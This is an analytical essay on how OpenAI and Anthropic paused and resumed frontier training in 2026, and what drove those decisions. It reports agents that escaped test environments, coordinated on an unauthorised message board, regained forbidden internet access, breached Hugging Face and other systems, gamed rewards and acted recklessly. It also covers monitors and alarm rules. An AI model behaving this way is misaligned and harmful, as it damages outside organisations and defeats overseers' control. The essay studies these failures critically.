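Neither company has said how much these pauses cost. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described great cost and delays. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which continues after a pause ends and uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. If those models took up half of a research budget, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

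The two-week pause also delayed OpenAI's progress by less than two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began, according to Shepparton News.

### How the pauses ended

OpenAI set conditions for ending its pauses instead of dates. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted its largest run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. The September pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out more simulated attacks on its own systems.

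*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI seems to be counting from 20 September, when the escape happened and it stopped the affected run. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents involving government websites, OpenAI decided to halt development. If the wider pause began only then, most of the work stopped for six days.

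The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI's most advanced training had resumed three weeks earlier.

OpenAI replaced the pause with a restriction. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it is now training its most capable models without live internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. This could matter more than the pause if OpenAI keeps to it for years. However, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not say what improvements would justify reconnecting the models. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether a decision to relax the restriction is justified or merely convenient.

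Anthropic also resumed testing and training in stages. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company restarted outside cyber evaluations with new rules for its partners, who must isolate the tests properly, tell the model what is off limits and monitor its actions in real time. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, with a new system that detects escape attempts, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

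A short pause can be substantive, because some repairs take only two weeks. But OpenAI's first repairs were incomplete. After July, it cut many of the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Before the October restart, AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to attack its defences found weaknesses in almost every service it had kept. OpenAI could have done that search in August, before it restarted its largest run.

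Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's word for some of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

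### Harm, a failed test and a written threshold

An executive who has heard only that superintelligence might escape human control still has to work out which of the company's activities is dangerous, who should deal with it and what they should do. Much of this is clearer after real harm has occurred. For example, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents had discussed on their unauthorised message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. This suggested rewarding agents for stopping safely when a task looks impossible. OpenAI's security team was already responsible for responding, and Hugging Face could ask it what had gone wrong.

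When an incident has a specific cause, the developer's response can also be too narrow. Anthropic first described its July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the test environments should not have been online. After a longer investigation, it published a correction, concluding that its models had also ignored evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. A company can correct a faulty setting in a day, but teaching a model not to be reckless requires changing how the model is trained, so managers have an incentive to stop at the first diagnosis.

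A failed test can be as specific as an incident without anyone outside the company getting hurt. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving their task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6.1 Astra never did. An engineer can rerun such a test after changing the model to see whether the rate falls. The researchers who objected to releasing Astra could also point to results and ask for one decision.

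Tests miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found. Executives can also doubt that a model would act the same way outside a test, a doubt that a real break-in rules out.

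The Astra decision differs because the model had done well. It scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. These results gave OpenAI a reason to stop some of the work because it had a threshold for dangerous ability. Without one, a company would normally treat them as a reason to launch sooner.

The threshold also made the decision quicker. OpenAI ran its evaluations over a few days, reached its conclusion on 6 August and announced the pause the next day. Its executives had to judge whether the results might meet a definition, rather than agree on how likely a catastrophe was, and they acted before they were sure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because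 of cyber concerns.

OpenAI can still change its thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework by 18 August. OpenAI said it wanted to extend its safeguards, so the new version may be stricter. One test is whether Astra's August results would still have stopped any work under the new text. The threshold also didn't prevent a launch. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, judged its safeguards sufficient and said it would release the model soon, initially limiting its strongest cyber abilities to a group of testers.

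A company can learn from a break-in because it still exists afterwards, which would not be true of extinction. If it acts only after accidents, it is relying on smaller accidents to happen first and to resemble the catastrophe. Tests and thresholds can prompt action earlier, but someone has to decide what to measure before an accident has shown what to look for, and that decision requires an argument.

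### When an incident was not enough

OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before the break-in. Its agents left the first message for one another on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but no pause followed. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up another board and regained internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

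This comparison is closer than any between two companies, because one company responded differently to the same kind of behaviour within two months. The obvious difference is that, by the second time, another company had suffered damage. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, so they may have failed to act because nobody told them. Separating these explanations would require finding out how far up the company the May observations were reported. METR and Redwood would have been well placed to do that, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

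OpenAI responded with clearer rules about who must react to an alarm and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A month later, in the September escape, the training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. A company needs to practise such a rule before it can rely on it, as the research on threat rigidity would suggest.

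Companies also drew different conclusions. In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, described Anthropic's pause in training as smaller than OpenAI's. The smaller pause may have been proportionate, because each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated. Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

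People can't respond to an incident they don't know about. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests and missed a break-in from January, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. A company can also repair its own systems quickly but be slow to tell the people affected. Australia's government learned of the breach of a Medicare portal only after a delay.

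### Did earlier warnings make the response possible?

Someone who has spent years making arguments could reply that earlier warnings gave the companies the staff, tests and policies they needed to react quickly in 2026. OpenAI, for example, had its framework long before any model came near the Critical level. Before July it had also built systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These covered many training runs but not the evaluations in which the break-in began. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The company could extend an existing tool, which takes much less time than inventing one.

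Anthropic went further before it knew of any break-in. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy while its product teams paused most new features. No public scandal preceded these sacrifices. However, the reasons Anthropic gives are mostly problems it found in its own systems, such as flawed training tasks accumulating faster than staff could fix them. Warnings may have taught its staff to look for such flaws. Anthropic also admits that its preparations overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened.

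The companies' files could show how much credit the warnings deserve, if they record who proposed each tool or rule that mattered in July and August, when, and why. It would support the reply if the first proposal to monitor models' reasoning cited arguments about deceptive AI, but those arguments would deserve less credit if it cited customers' complaints about faulty code. Minutes from 6 and 7 August could show whether executives consulted the framework to decide what to do about Astra or mentioned it only in the announcement.

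If the reply is right, a company should react fastest where it has prepared most. OpenAI's actions that summer fit this prediction. It acted on Astra within a day of reaching a conclusion that its framework had anticipated, but it took no action for weeks on the signs in May, for which its rules on raising an alarm were weak. Two cases at one company are not much evidence, and they differ in other ways. A better test would compare how quickly several companies reacted to similar incidents with how many safety staff each had beforehand.

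### Other reasons to stop

Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster. Any firm would want to fix such a breach before continuing, so OpenAI had a reason to pause even if it did not believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

Fear of lawsuits could explain why the company notified the victims, brought in outside investigators and stopped the kind of work that had damaged another company. Fear of lawsuits explains the Astra decision less well because Astra had hurt nobody, though releasing such a model carelessly could have led to some.

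Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, which could have made them more or less willing to pause. Because they shared this incentive, the planned sales alone can't explain why OpenAI paused more than Anthropic did in August.

OpenAI said the July incident had not affected its products or customers' data, and most of its changes were to research systems that customers never see. If it had mainly wanted to keep customers' trust, it would probably have started with the products they use. However, a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its own computers has good reason to care how those agents behave in OpenAI's computers.

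Government pressure was mixed. Lawmakers called for new measures after the summer's incidents, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office publicised a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. But in late September, as OpenAI's wider pause became public, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra, and a White House official described the delay as voluntary. OpenAI also asked California to require companies to monitor their most advanced models during training and evaluation, according to its *Pacing our model development*. Such a rule would impose on rivals a burden OpenAI had already taken on, so either caution or self-interest could explain the request.

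Two companies and eight decisions are too few to separate these explanations. The decisions also weren't independent, because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and OpenAI's response in September built on what it had done in August. Most of the pressures grew at the same time, and by the end of September the same executives faced worried staff, impatient lawmakers and possible lawsuits. Researchers would learn more from cases where one of these pressures was missing, such as a break-in that never became public or a failed test at a company with no plans to sell shares.

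OpenAI probably has records of some of those cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If OpenAI published the date of each incident, the damage caused, which executives heard about it and what work stopped as a result, outsiders could compare the incidents that made the news with those that didn't.
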